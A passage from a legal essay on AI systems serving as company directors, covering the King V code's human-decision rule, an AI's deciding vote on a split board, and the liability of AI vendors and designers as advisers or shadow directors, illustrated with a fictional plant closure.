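In *Corporate Management in the Age of AI* (2019), Martin Petrin expected that a single AI program might eventually replace the whole board. His later work on accountability focuses on the company's liability and on its managers' duties to supervise how it uses AI. Company liability would help the 600 workers if the closure broke employment law, since they could sue the company without having to prove which part of the software failed.

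King V, the South African governance code published in October 2025, is based on the view that humans must decide. The strongest reason is that someone should have to answer to the people a decision harms, and be able to weigh considerations missing from the data. However, directors who took four minutes to approve the closure would formally satisfy the rule but fail the standard in *Van Gorkom*.

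It is also unclear what a vote would add to good advice. On a board of eight humans and one AI, the AI's vote changes a majority decision only when the humans split four to four. The AI would then decide the most contested questions, and no human director would be responsible for the deciding vote. An AI adviser could make the same arguments without that power. Until there is evidence that boards with a voting AI do better than boards with an AI adviser, King V's position seems safer.

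### Duties of the designers and trainers

Company liability compensates outsiders, but an AI's bad advice may mainly harm the company itself. If closing the plant costs the fictional employer $6 million a year, whether it can recover anything from the people who built the AI director currently depends mostly on its contract with the vendor.

One argument for a stricter duty is that designers and trainers shape every recommendation the AI makes. They choose what it optimises for, which examples it learns from and when it stops looking for information. A human director who neglected these things could face a lawsuit. Li's proposal includes a right to sue the AI, but an AI has no assets, so that right is worth little unless somebody else has to pay the damages or insure the AI. Delaware's draft leaves a similar gap, because it shields most owners and doesn't mention developers.

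The main argument against treating designers like directors is that a director must put one company's interests first. A vendor with 500 customers cannot do that, especially if some compete with each other. If every customer could sue over every disappointing strategy, vendors would charge far more or refuse to supply boards.

An adviser's duties fit most cases better. A lawyer or investment bank does not guarantee that a merger will succeed, but it must do competent work within its assignment. Under these duties, the vendor of an AI director would have to test the system for board decisions, warn customers about known faults, keep their secrets and disclose conflicts, such as work for a company that wants to buy the plant. The maker of a general model who never agreed to this use would owe less, and a company that adapts the model for a particular board would owe more.

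A vendor that continues to control the AI's judgement after the sale can resemble a "shadow director". UK company law uses this term for someone whose instructions the directors usually follow, except people who only give professional advice. The definition may not fit a vendor that instructs software instead of people, but the reasoning behind it still applies. Suppose the vendor can change the AI's priorities overnight without the board seeing the change, and the human directors nearly always follow the AI. The vendor then has more influence over the company than most of its directors, and should owe it loyalty as well as care. A vendor that serves competing companies could not accept a duty of loyalty, so it would have to give the board control over changes to the AI's priorities.
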